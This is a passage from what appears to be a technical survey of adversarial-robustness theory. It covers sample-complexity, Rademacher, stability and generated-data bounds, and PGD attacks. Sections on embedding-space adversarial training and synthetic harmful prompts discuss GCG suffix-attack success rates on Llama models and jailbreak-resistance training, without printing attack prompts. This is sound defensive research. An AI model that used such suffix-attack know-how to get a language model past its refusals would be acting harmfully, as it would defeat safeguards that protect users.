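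After $n$ examples, the learner has a best estimate $\bar z$ of $\theta^*$ and some remaining uncertainty. Given those examples, new positive examples follow a distribution centred at $\bar z$, and new negative examples follow one of the same shape centred at $-\bar z$. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The expected error is one half, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

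The attacker can do this only if no entry of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With few examples the estimate is cautious and its entries are small, with a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. The largest of $d$ such entries is bigger by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. At the noise level $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$, the attack therefore works as long as

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

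So the averaging classifier is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

The result depends on the high noise level and on the learner having no prior knowledge of $\theta^*$. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have much less noise, and that an algorithm could succeed on realistic values of $\theta^*$ while failing on most others. The constants also matter, because $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ is about 7 for a CIFAR10 photograph, so the theorem gives no reason to think that 50,000 photographs are too few. The theorem establishes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but evidence about real datasets has to come from experiments.

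### Data that make robustness cheap

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed the Bernoulli model, in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. Each entry of $x$ agrees with the corresponding entry of $y\theta^*$ with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \tau$, where $\tau$ can be as small as a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy.

Here, no linear classifier can withstand changes larger than $3\tau$, and at attack sizes comparable to $\tau$, the number of examples a linear classifier needs again grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

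A small non-linear step before classification removes the need for these extra examples. It replaces every non-negative entry by $+1$ and every negative entry by $-1$. An attacker who moves each entry by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. One training example then gives a robust error of at most 1% for every $\varepsilon < 1$.

Although the two models are about equally hard for ordinary learning, one needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples for robust learning, while the other needs no extra examples. Ordinary accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much data robust training requires. The rounding trick depends on the data being nearly binary. Schmidt and colleagues found that it helped on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR10.

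### Bounds that hold for a whole class of models

The Gaussian and Bernoulli results describe particular distributions. Another approach fixes a class of models and bounds the sampling error for any distribution. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class can fit noise. Each training example gets a random sign, and the complexity is the best correlation between those signs and the outputs of any function in the class, averaged over random assignments. A class that can fit random signs can also fit accidental patterns in the training set.

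Yin and colleagues applied this measure to the robust loss. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}} \le R_{\mathrm{emp}} + 2B\,\mathfrak{R} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses. Because the inequality holds for every model at once, it covers the one that training selects. For 50,000 examples, $B = 1$ and 99% confidence, the last term is only 0.022, so $\mathfrak{R}$ usually decides whether the bound is useful.

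For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues found how much an attack adds. Suppose the weights satisfy $\lVert w\rVert_p \le W$, and let $1/p + 1/q' = 1$. The attack raises the complexity of the classifier's scores by at most

$$\varepsilon W\,\frac{d^{1/q'}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and the total is never below a constant fraction of this amount. The factor $d^{1/q'}$ comes from $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, the damage an attack can do. If the class limits $\lVert w\rVert_1$ directly ($p = 1$), the factor is 1 and dimension drops out. If it limits the Euclidean length ($p = 2$), a vector of length $W$ can have $\lVert w\rVert_1 = W\sqrt{d}$, and the factor is $\sqrt{d}$. In experiments on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that penalising $\lVert w\rVert_1$ reduced the robust generalisation gap and that the gap grew with dimension.

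The explicit $\sqrt{d}$ can make the effect of an attack look larger than it is. The ordinary complexity under a Euclidean limit depends on the length of the inputs, which also grows with $\sqrt{d}$ if each extra colour value is about as bright as the others. For photographs with a root-mean-square colour value of 0.5, an attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ raises the complexity bound by less than a tenth. The effect in the linear theory is real, but at that scale it is too small to explain a large gap in image classifiers.

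Yin and colleagues proved that the complexity is at least proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ for neural networks with a limit on the product of their layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input). This lower bound shows that some network in the class could have a large gap, but training may not pick that network.

They also gave an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. The bound has no explicit power of the dimension if the absolute weights of the first layer are limited. It replaces the exact robust loss with a larger quantity that a computer can evaluate efficiently, which avoids finding the exact maximum but gives a looser estimate.

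### When choosing the best training score can fail

An older measure of a class is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite and there are enough independent examples, the classifier that makes the fewest training mistakes is close to the best in its class. Yin and colleagues report that Cullina and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not rise under attack. Yin and colleagues add that this result does not explain the observed difficulty of robust generalisation.

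Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the guarantee can fail for other classes. A *proper* learner must return a member of the class it searches, as adversarial training does when it returns the network with the lowest empirical robust risk. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1, and a perturbation set, for which every proper learner fails. For any such learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which its robust error is substantial with appreciable probability, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

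They also proved that for any class with finite VC dimension and any perturbation set, some *improper* learner succeeds, for example by training several robust members of the class on different subsets of the data and taking a majority vote. Their upper bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension.

Minimising the empirical robust risk need not give a low population robust risk, even with a perfect attack, perfect optimisation and independent examples from the right distribution. The hypothesis class used to prove this is artificial, and nobody has shown that practical networks behave like it.

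### More examples can lower ordinary accuracy

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) both concern performance on unperturbed inputs, though their titles seem to contradict the case for collecting more data. The "gap" in the first title is the difference in ordinary test error between a robustly trained model and a normally trained one, not the data-approximation gap.

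A one-dimensional version of their Gaussian setting shows how more data can hurt. Let $x$ be $y$ plus standard normal noise, let the loss be $-y\,w x$, and restrict the weight $w$ to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker may shift $x$ by 1.5. If $m$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training set, the empirical robust risk is

$$-w m + 1.5\,|w|.$$

The best weight is $1$ if $m > 1.5$, $-1$ if $m < -1.5$, and $0$ otherwise. With more examples, $m$ approaches its true value of 1, so the best weight becomes 0 and the model's output no longer depends on its input.

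| Training examples | Average loss, unperturbed inputs | Population robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| 25 | −0.006 | 0.003 |

The loss on unperturbed inputs rises towards zero, the level of random guessing, while the population robust risk falls, as expected. When the class means lie at $\pm 1$, an attacker who can shift the input by 1.5 makes it useless, and the extra examples help the model learn to ignore it.

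Min and colleagues found that the effect of more training data on the loss on unperturbed inputs depends on the attacker's strength. Against a weak attacker, more data reduce this loss. Against a medium-strength attacker, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again as data are added. Against a strong attacker, it starts to rise almost immediately. These results use simple distributions and mostly a linear loss. They are a reason for caution about judging robust training by ordinary test accuracy, but they do not show that more data increase the population robust risk.

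### The part of a bound that more data do not shrink

*Stability* bounds take into account the training procedure, which determines the final model but is left out of Rademacher and VC bounds. They are based on how much the trained model's robust loss changes when one training example is replaced with a fresh draw from the same distribution. If the loss barely changes, the model depends little on any single example, and its expected sampling error is small.

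Suppose two training runs use data that differ in one of $n$ examples, and both take $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ in a single pass through the data. When a step uses the example that differs, the distance between the two runs' parameters can grow by up to $2\alpha L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters. This happens with probability $1/n$ at each step. In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss and small steps, the other steps do not increase the distance.

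In adversarial training they can. If the parameters of the runs differ even slightly, the attack may pick different perturbations of the same photograph. The two gradients can then differ by as much as $\eta = 2\varepsilon L_z$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. Each shared step can therefore add $\alpha\eta$ to the distance. Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{expected sampling error} \;\le\; \eta\,\alpha L T + \frac{2\alpha L^2 T}{n}.$$

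Up to constants, this is the bound from *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), as Wang and colleagues restate it. The term $\eta\alpha LT$ grows with the perturbation size and is not divided by $n$. With $L = 1$, $\alpha T = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.12 for 100 examples and 0.1002 for 10,000, and it stays above 0.1 however many more are added.

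Wang and colleagues made the other part of the bound depend on the data distribution, through the variance of the gradients and the quality of the starting point, but the term $\eta\alpha LT$ remained. For non-convex losses, they state that the bound shrinks as a power of $n$ after one pass through the data, but that rate is correct only when $\eta = 0$. For any positive $\eta$, the powers of $n$ in their formula cancel and the bound levels off.

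An upper bound may contain a term that persists as $n$ grows even if the error itself does not. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, the Rademacher bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the persistent term in that case must come from the method of proof. It is less clear whether the error persists for deep networks. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks on four image datasets and found that the gap between training and test robustness widened as $\varepsilon$ increased. This agrees with the bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$ but does not test its dependence on $n$.

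### Smoothness and noisy labels

Work from 2026 connects sampling error to the *law of robustness*. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj introduced it for two-layer networks, and Bubeck and Sellke later proved a more general version under certain assumptions about the data. Under the law, a model that fits noisy training data very closely must either have far more parameters than an ordinary fit requires or be very sensitive to changes in its input. The usual measure of sensitivity is the *Lipschitz constant* $\Lambda$, the largest change in output per unit change in input.

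More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, begin with a short argument. Let the loss be the squared error, and let $v$ be the part of it that random noise in the labels makes unavoidable. No model can have a population robust risk below $v$. Suppose a model's unperturbed training loss is $\hat r$, which is below $v$ because the model has memorised some of the noise. An attacker who moves the input by a distance of at most $\rho$ changes the output by at most $\Lambda\rho$, so the empirical robust risk is at most $(\sqrt{\hat r} + \Lambda\rho)^2$. Hence

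$$R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}} \;\ge\; v - \big(\sqrt{\hat r} + \Lambda\rho\big)^2.$$

With $v = 0.25$, $\hat r = 0.04$ and $\Lambda\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth model that has memorised noise looks robust on its training set but cannot be as robust on fresh data. At $\Lambda\rho = 0.3$ the lower bound is zero, because a model that sensitive may already have high robust risk on the training set.

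More and colleagues combined this with upper bounds on Rademacher complexity to find how large $\Lambda$ must be. For the whole class of bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the required $\Lambda$ grows at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$, the same order as in earlier work without an attacker. When they restricted the class to functions with a small robust loss, the required $\Lambda$ also depended on $\rho$.

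These rates are of little use for images. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.0035, and doubling it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many examples. The class of all smooth functions is also far larger than the set of functions a trained network is likely to reach. The analysis requires noisy labels and squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy. More and colleagues list other losses and an experimental test as future work. The gap inequality is more useful because it does not involve the dimension.

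### A bound for embedding-space training

Fu and Wang studied continuous adversarial training of language models through *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In their simplified version, each prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved case. The model is a transformer with linear attention and an embedding matrix. Training perturbs the embeddings of the solved examples by up to $\varepsilon$ each. The test attack perturbs the original inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$, to imitate an adversarial suffix. The robust risk is then at most

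$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \lambda_i^4}{\lambda_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.

If the embedding matrix stays the same, a larger $\varepsilon$ in training lowers the bound on damage from attacks on the original inputs. Fu and Wang use this to explain why embedding attacks in training can protect against text attacks. However, the matrix is learned in training and may change with $\varepsilon$, and the $O(1)$ term keeps the bound from approaching zero. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, a particular parameter initialization and an easier training objective that upper-bounds the original.

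The bound does not include the number of training examples. $N$ is the prompt length, and the training objective averages over the entire distribution of tasks, as if the developer had infinitely many, so the sampling error is zero by assumption. The bound addresses transfer from one perturbation set to another.

Fu and Wang used the formula to design a penalty that keeps the singular values close together, and tested it on six language models with mixed results. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of GCG suffix attacks fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the success rate of a different suffix attack rose from 4.4% to 9.0%, and the quality score fell from 45.7 to 29.7. They also changed the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

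### Why coverage error escapes these bounds

All the upper bounds above assume that fresh inputs have the same distribution as the training examples. Rademacher arguments compare the training set with a second, imaginary one from the same source. Stability arguments replace one training example with a fresh draw. Fu and Wang test on the same distribution of tasks that they train on. If the training source $s$ differs from the target $q$, the same proofs bound $R_{\mathrm{src}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ but not $R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{src}}$.

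The missing part can be large in the Gaussian model. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sigma = 3.7$ still, a developer with unlimited examples would learn weights exactly equal to the source's class mean. The target's class mean is the same except that 40% of its entries have the opposite sign. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the robust error on the source is practically zero. On the target, the ordinary error is only about 0.15%, because the two means still agree enough to classify unperturbed inputs, but the robust error is about 77%, practically all of it coverage error.

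Schmidt and colleagues connect their result to distribution shift. Their attacker shifts every example of a class by the same vector, which has the same effect as moving the class means before sampling the test data. The lower bound therefore also applies when the test distribution shifts by up to $\varepsilon$ per entry. This shows that small shifts can do as much harm as an attack, but the result gives no upper limit on the harm from a shift that has already happened.

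In an example with real photographs, Wang and colleagues poisoned both the training and the test data, using attacks designed to destroy robustness on clean photographs. The gap between training and test robustness shrank for several of these attacks, consistent with their bound. A developer who checked only held-out photographs from the poisoned source would see a small gap and could still have a model that fails on clean photographs.

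## What theory guarantees for generated training data

A developer who cannot collect enough inputs from the target distribution $q$ can train a generative model to imitate it and draw training inputs from that model. The generative model's distribution $p$ is then a *surrogate distribution*. If $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the average robust loss over $p$, then

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}} = (R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{gen}}) + (R_{\mathrm{gen}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}}).$$

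The earlier split into coverage error and sampling error applies here, with $p$ as the training source. Generated inputs are easy to produce, so the developer can shrink the sampling error by drawing more of them, but the coverage error remains. Two papers bound the coverage error, one for images and one for harmful prompts, using different measures of the distance between $p$ and $q$.

### A bound for images

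Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, measured the robustness of a classifier $h$ by the average distance from an input to the nearest input that $h$ gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\min_{x' :\, h(x') \ne y} d(x, x')\Big].$$

The distance $d$ could be the largest change in any colour value. An input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero.

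To compare the two distributions, pair each real photograph with a generated one of the same class, so that the pairing uses up both distributions exactly. The *conditional Wasserstein distance* $W$ is the average distance within pairs under the best possible pairing. If the classes occur in the same proportions in both distributions, then for every classifier

$$\lvert \mathrm{Rob}(h, q) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, p)\rvert \le W.$$

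The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose a generated photograph is 10 brightness steps from the nearest image that the classifier mislabels, and the real photograph paired with it is 1 step from the generated one. The real photograph must then be between 9 and 11 steps from its own nearest mislabeled image. Averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

No smaller bound that depends only on $W$ can hold for every classifier. Sehwag and colleagues showed this by moving each real example part of the way towards the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, which produces a surrogate for which the bound holds with equality. They left open whether a particular training algorithm could do better. They also showed that the bound shrinks to $(1-\lambda)W$ if a share $\lambda$ of the training distribution is real.

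### From average distance to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs with no mistake within a fixed distance, and the theorem does not bound how much that share differs between generated and real data. Suppose every generated photograph is 8.1 steps from a mistake and every real one is 7.9 steps away. The average distances differ by only 0.2 steps, but with a limit of 8 steps, robust accuracy is 100% on generated photographs and 0% on real ones.

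The same pairing does give a bound on robust accuracy if the developer demands some slack, although Sehwag and colleagues do not state one. Let $E_p(a)$ and $E_q(a)$ be the shares of generated and real inputs with a mistake within distance $a$. For any slack $r > 0$,

$$E_q(\varepsilon) \le E_p(\varepsilon + r) + \frac{W}{r}.$$

Each real input is paired with a generated one, and the average distance between partners is $W$. If the classifier makes a mistake within $\varepsilon$ of a real input, either it also makes one within $\varepsilon + r$ of the generated partner or the partners are more than $r$ apart. At most a share $W/r$ of the pairs can be that far apart. With $W = 0.1$ steps and $r = 2$ steps, the robust error on real photographs at a radius of 8 steps is therefore at most 5 percentage points above the robust error on generated ones at 10 steps.

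Without slack, a small Wasserstein distance guarantees very little. Suppose the first colour value in every real photograph is an odd number of brightness steps, and a generator copies real photographs exactly except that it lowers this value by one step. Then $W$ is a single step, but a classifier that gives the right label only when the value is even would be right on every generated photograph and wrong on every real one.

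Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, proved a general version of this for ordinary classification, without an attacker. They also built such a classifier for realistic images by using four image generators to recreate photographs of eight kinds of big cat and bear, then training a network on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training did not produce a gap anywhere near this large. Across 90 network designs trained only on generated images, the error on generated images predicted the error on real ones fairly well.

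Odunlami and colleagues recovered a guarantee by limiting how quickly the classifier's score and the true label probabilities can change with the input. Robustness on the generated images has a similar effect, because a classifier that withstands 8-step changes to generated photographs cannot reverse its prediction when one value moves by a single step. Adversarial training therefore has a better theoretical guarantee than ordinary training for this kind of mismatch.

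### Estimating the distance

It is hard to calculate $W$ from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues used a *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell real images from generated ones. They let an attacker change each image by up to $\varepsilon$ to confuse it. If the two distributions are close, small changes are enough to make their images indistinguishable. Their measure, ARC, adds up the best discriminator's advantage over guessing at every attack size:

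$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \Big(A(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $A(\varepsilon)$ is its accuracy under attack. In the odd-and-even example, the discriminator is perfect until the attacker can move each image by half a step, and after that it can only guess. ARC is therefore a quarter of a step.

In practice, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a separate discriminator at each attack size. They compared seven generators of CIFAR10-like images and found that ranking them by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of classifiers trained on their images. Three common measures of image quality or similarity did not give that order. A diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, had the lowest ARC at 0.06, and the others ranged from 0.32 to 1.55.

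ARC ranked these generators well, but it cannot certify that any of them has a small $W$. Sehwag and colleagues proved that $W \ge 4\,\mathrm{ARC}$, which bounds $W$ only from below, so $W$ can be large even when ARC is small. For example, a generator that draws perfect images but swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" has an ARC of zero, because the discriminator is not given the labels. Its conditional Wasserstein distance can still be large. Label errors are a practical concern because the best generator in the comparison produced unlabelled images, which a separate classifier had to label.

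*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a generalization bound for ordinary training that depends on how much the trained model's outputs differ between real and generated inputs. The bound can be small even if the inputs themselves are far apart, as long as the model's outputs on them are similar and its loss on the generated ones is low. Checking whether the outputs are similar requires some real inputs.

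### The bound for harmful prompts

Hu and colleagues target $\tilde q$, the distribution obtained by restricting $q$, the distribution of natural prompt-response pairs, to harmful responses. If one pair in 1,000 under $q$ has a harmful response, the restriction makes each of those pairs 1,000 times as probable. It doesn't change the relative frequencies of harmful responses or the distribution of prompts for each one, so $\tilde q(x \mid y) = q(x \mid y)$ for every harmful response $y$.

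The surrogate $p(x \mid y)$ therefore only has to generate prompts for a given harmful response. It is a diffusion language model, which can hold the response fixed and fill in the prompt before it.

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let $t$ be the average distance between true and generated prompts over harmful responses:

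$$t = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot \mid y),\, p(\cdot \mid y)\big)\big].$$

Theorem 3.1 of Hu and colleagues states that if the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\lvert R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{gen}}\rvert \le 2Mt.$$

Both risks draw responses from the same distribution, so their difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(\cdot\mid y)}[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}]\Big].$$

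Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, equivalently define total variation as half the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$. The robust loss divided by $M$ is such a function, so the quantity in brackets is at most $2M$ times the distance for that response in absolute value. Averaging over responses completes the proof.

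The theorem would be false if $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ were defined over $q$, as in the main text, instead of $\tilde q$. A perfect surrogate would have $t = 0$, but $R_{\mathrm{gen}}$ would still exclude the harmless responses that make up most of $q$.

The theorem holds for every perturbation set and every model, including one trained on the generated prompts. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal, the bound tightens to $t$. For example, if $t = 0.05$ and an ideal attacker succeeds on 2% of generated prompts, the same attacker would succeed on at most 7% of prompts drawn from $\tilde q$. The theorem therefore gives a meaningful guarantee about coverage error, provided that $t$ is small.

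### How close the surrogate has to be

Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most $2M$, so the theorem is informative only if $t$ is well below 1. Small errors in a generative model can add up to a large $t$ over a long prompt. Hu and colleagues do not discuss this accumulation.

Suppose prompts have 100 independent tokens. The *Bhattacharyya coefficient* measures the overlap between two distributions $a$ and $b$ as $\sum_v \sqrt{a(v)\,b(v)}$, which is 1 if they are identical. Let it be 0.98 for every token. A surrogate would reach about this value if it chose between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30% where the true distribution has 50% each. For independent tokens the coefficients multiply, a property that Gibbs and Su describe under the name Hellinger affinity. One minus the total variation distance is $\sum_v \min(a(v), b(v))$, which cannot exceed the coefficient, so

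$$t \ge 1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.867.$$

The bound is then no better than $1.73M$, compared with the trivial $2M$. With 20 tokens it could be as low as $0.66M$. Getting $t$ down to 0.05 with 100 tokens would require each coefficient to be at least about 0.9995. In the two-word case, that means probabilities no further apart than about 53% and 47%. Tokens in real prompts depend on one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the distance can grow.

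A large $t$ makes the bound uninformative, but the true gap may still be small. In the odd-and-even example, the total variation distance is 1 although each pair of photographs differs by only one brightness step. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density $1 + \sin(2\pi n x)$ on $[0, 1]$. As $n$ grows, its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution goes to zero, but its total variation distance stays at $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

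Real image generators show the same pattern. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, a discriminator distinguished the best generator's images from real CIFAR10 photographs with 98.3% accuracy when there was no attacker. With equal numbers of each, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about $2 \times 0.983 - 1 = 0.966$. A bound like Theorem 3.1 would therefore be at least $1.93M$, yet adding these images to the training set improved robustness on real photographs. Prompts might behave the same way, but a Wasserstein bound for text would need a distance under which nearby prompts have similar robust losses.

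Another condition requires only that the surrogate give every prompt at least $1/K$ of its true probability. If the loss is also never negative, then $R_{\mathrm{pop}} \le K R_{\mathrm{gen}}$. Odunlami and colleagues use conditions of this type to carry learning rates over from generated to real data. With $K = 10$, a 0.1% failure rate on generated prompts means at most 1% on real ones. But $K$ can be enormous for text. In the two-word example with 100 tokens, the prompt whose probability the surrogate underestimates most gives $K = (0.5/0.3)^{100}$, or about $10^{22}$.

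The constant $M$ is also a problem because Hu and colleagues train on a difference of log-probabilities, which has no upper limit. If a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.001, the refusal term alone is about 69. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would enforce a limit, but their listed training settings include no clip, and they removed the loss thresholds used in earlier work.

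### From the theorem to the training set

The theorem assumes that harmful responses come from the true distribution and that there are unlimited generated prompts for each one. The experiments used the 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training portion, with one set of 16 filtered prompts for each. Let $R_{\mathrm{list}}$ be the risk with the listed responses and unlimited generated prompts, and $R_{\mathrm{filt}}$ the risk with the same responses and unlimited filtered prompts. The whole data-approximation gap is

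$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}} ={}& \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{gen}})}_{\text{imperfect surrogate}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{gen}} - R_{\mathrm{list}})}_{\text{listed responses}} \\
&+ \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{list}} - R_{\mathrm{filt}})}_{\text{filtering}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{filt}} - R_{\mathrm{emp}})}_{\text{16 prompts each}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Theorem 3.1 bounds only the first term. More prompts per response would reduce the last term but leave the second unchanged. If the list omits a kind of harmful response, the surrogate never receives it and so cannot generate prompts for it.

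Filtering can change the distribution drastically. If keeping 16 of 1,000 candidates acts like a fixed threshold that 1.6% of generated prompts pass, the total variation distance between the filtered and unfiltered prompts is $1 - 0.016 = 0.984$. Even if the diffusion model matched $q(x \mid y)$ perfectly, the theorem's bound for the filtered prompts would be $1.97M$. Filtering may still be a good idea, since attackers also keep the prompts that work, but the theorem does not justify it.

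Hu and colleagues report no estimate of $t$. They show that the generated prompts are diverse and often work on several models, but a generator that never wrote in the past tense could pass both tests. They also cite the gain in robustness from more prompts per behaviour as evidence for the theorem. Drawing more prompts from the same generator does not change $t$, so the gain is better evidence of a smaller sampling error. A discriminator trained to tell real prompts from generated ones could show that $t$ is large, but if it failed, a better one might still succeed.

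## How large the inner-maximisation error is

The bounds on sampling error and on generated data assume the robust loss is known exactly, but in practice a search has to estimate it. On some small image classifiers, a good search misses less than one percentage point of error. On other models, it misses nearly all of the error. Nobody has an exact figure for a large language model.

### Projected gradient descent

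Take a CIFAR10 photograph and a limit of 8 brightness steps per colour value. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) searches for a damaging change as follows:

1. Start from a random change inside the perturbation set $\Delta$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the damaging direction.
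4. Pull back to the limit any value that has moved by more than 8 steps in total.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\varepsilon$ for the limit,

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x + \delta^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose one value starts at $+3$, $\alpha$ is 2, and the loss keeps rising with that value. It moves to $+5$, then $+7$, then $+9$, which the clipping reduces to $+8$. (The method climbs the loss. It is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

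Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 networks with seven steps of projected gradient descent. Each image therefore needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the parameters, whereas ordinary training needs only the one for the parameters. On the hardware used in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), this training would have taken almost 83 hours.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

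After the attack, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. The worst change itself depends on $\theta$, so it might seem that training has to account for how the worst change will move. Danskin's theorem says that it does not. If the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is continuous and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

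where the right-hand side treats $\delta^*$ as fixed. For example, let the loss be $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. At $\theta = 0.6$ the worst change is $\delta = 0.6$. The robust loss is $\theta^2/2$, with slope 0.6, and the slope with $\delta$ held at 0.6 is also 0.6.

The theorem requires the true maximum, but PGD may return a change with a lower loss. Suppose $\Delta$ contains only two changes, with losses $1+\theta$ and $2-\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the second has the higher loss, but if the attack returns the first, training lowers $\theta$. At $\theta = -0.1$ the loss the attack found has fallen from 1 to 0.9, while the robust loss has risen from 2 to 2.1.

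A tie can cause the same problem even with a perfect attack. At $\theta = 0.5$ both changes give a loss of 1.5, and a training step based on the first change might lower $\theta$ to 0.4, which raises the robust loss to 1.6. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that following the negative gradient at any worst change lowers the robust loss, unless that gradient is zero. Their proof shows only that a step along the positive gradient raises it. The two statements are equivalent when the worst change is unique, but not when there is a tie.

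They do discuss two other limits. Common network components have kinks where no gradient exists, although training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD finds only local maxima, so they apply the theorem to a smaller set on which the local maximum is the highest point. Following the gradient downhill then lowers the worst loss over that smaller set. In practice, they found that the loss on attacked training examples fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the attacked loss also fell in the two-change example.

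### What random restarts can rule out

To see whether PGD was missing much larger losses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR10 test images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points in $\Delta$, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

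The experiment suggests that few starting points, if any, lead PGD to a much worse change. If 3 in 100,000 did, 100,000 random starts would miss them all only about 5% of the time. But the experiment could easily miss rarer ones. Suppose PGD reaches a much worse change only if 20 particular colour values, out of 3,072, start in the upper half of their range. About one starting point in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 random starts would miss them all 91% of the time.

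Mądry and colleagues accept that such isolated maxima may exist, but argue that attackers would struggle to find them too. They compare this with cryptography, which aims for security against opponents with limited computing power. That standard is reasonable for a security claim, but the claim then depends on attackers not finding better search methods.

Two attacks that reach similar losses can still give different accuracies, because a small increase in loss can change the predicted class of an image near the decision boundary. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

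### Training against a single step

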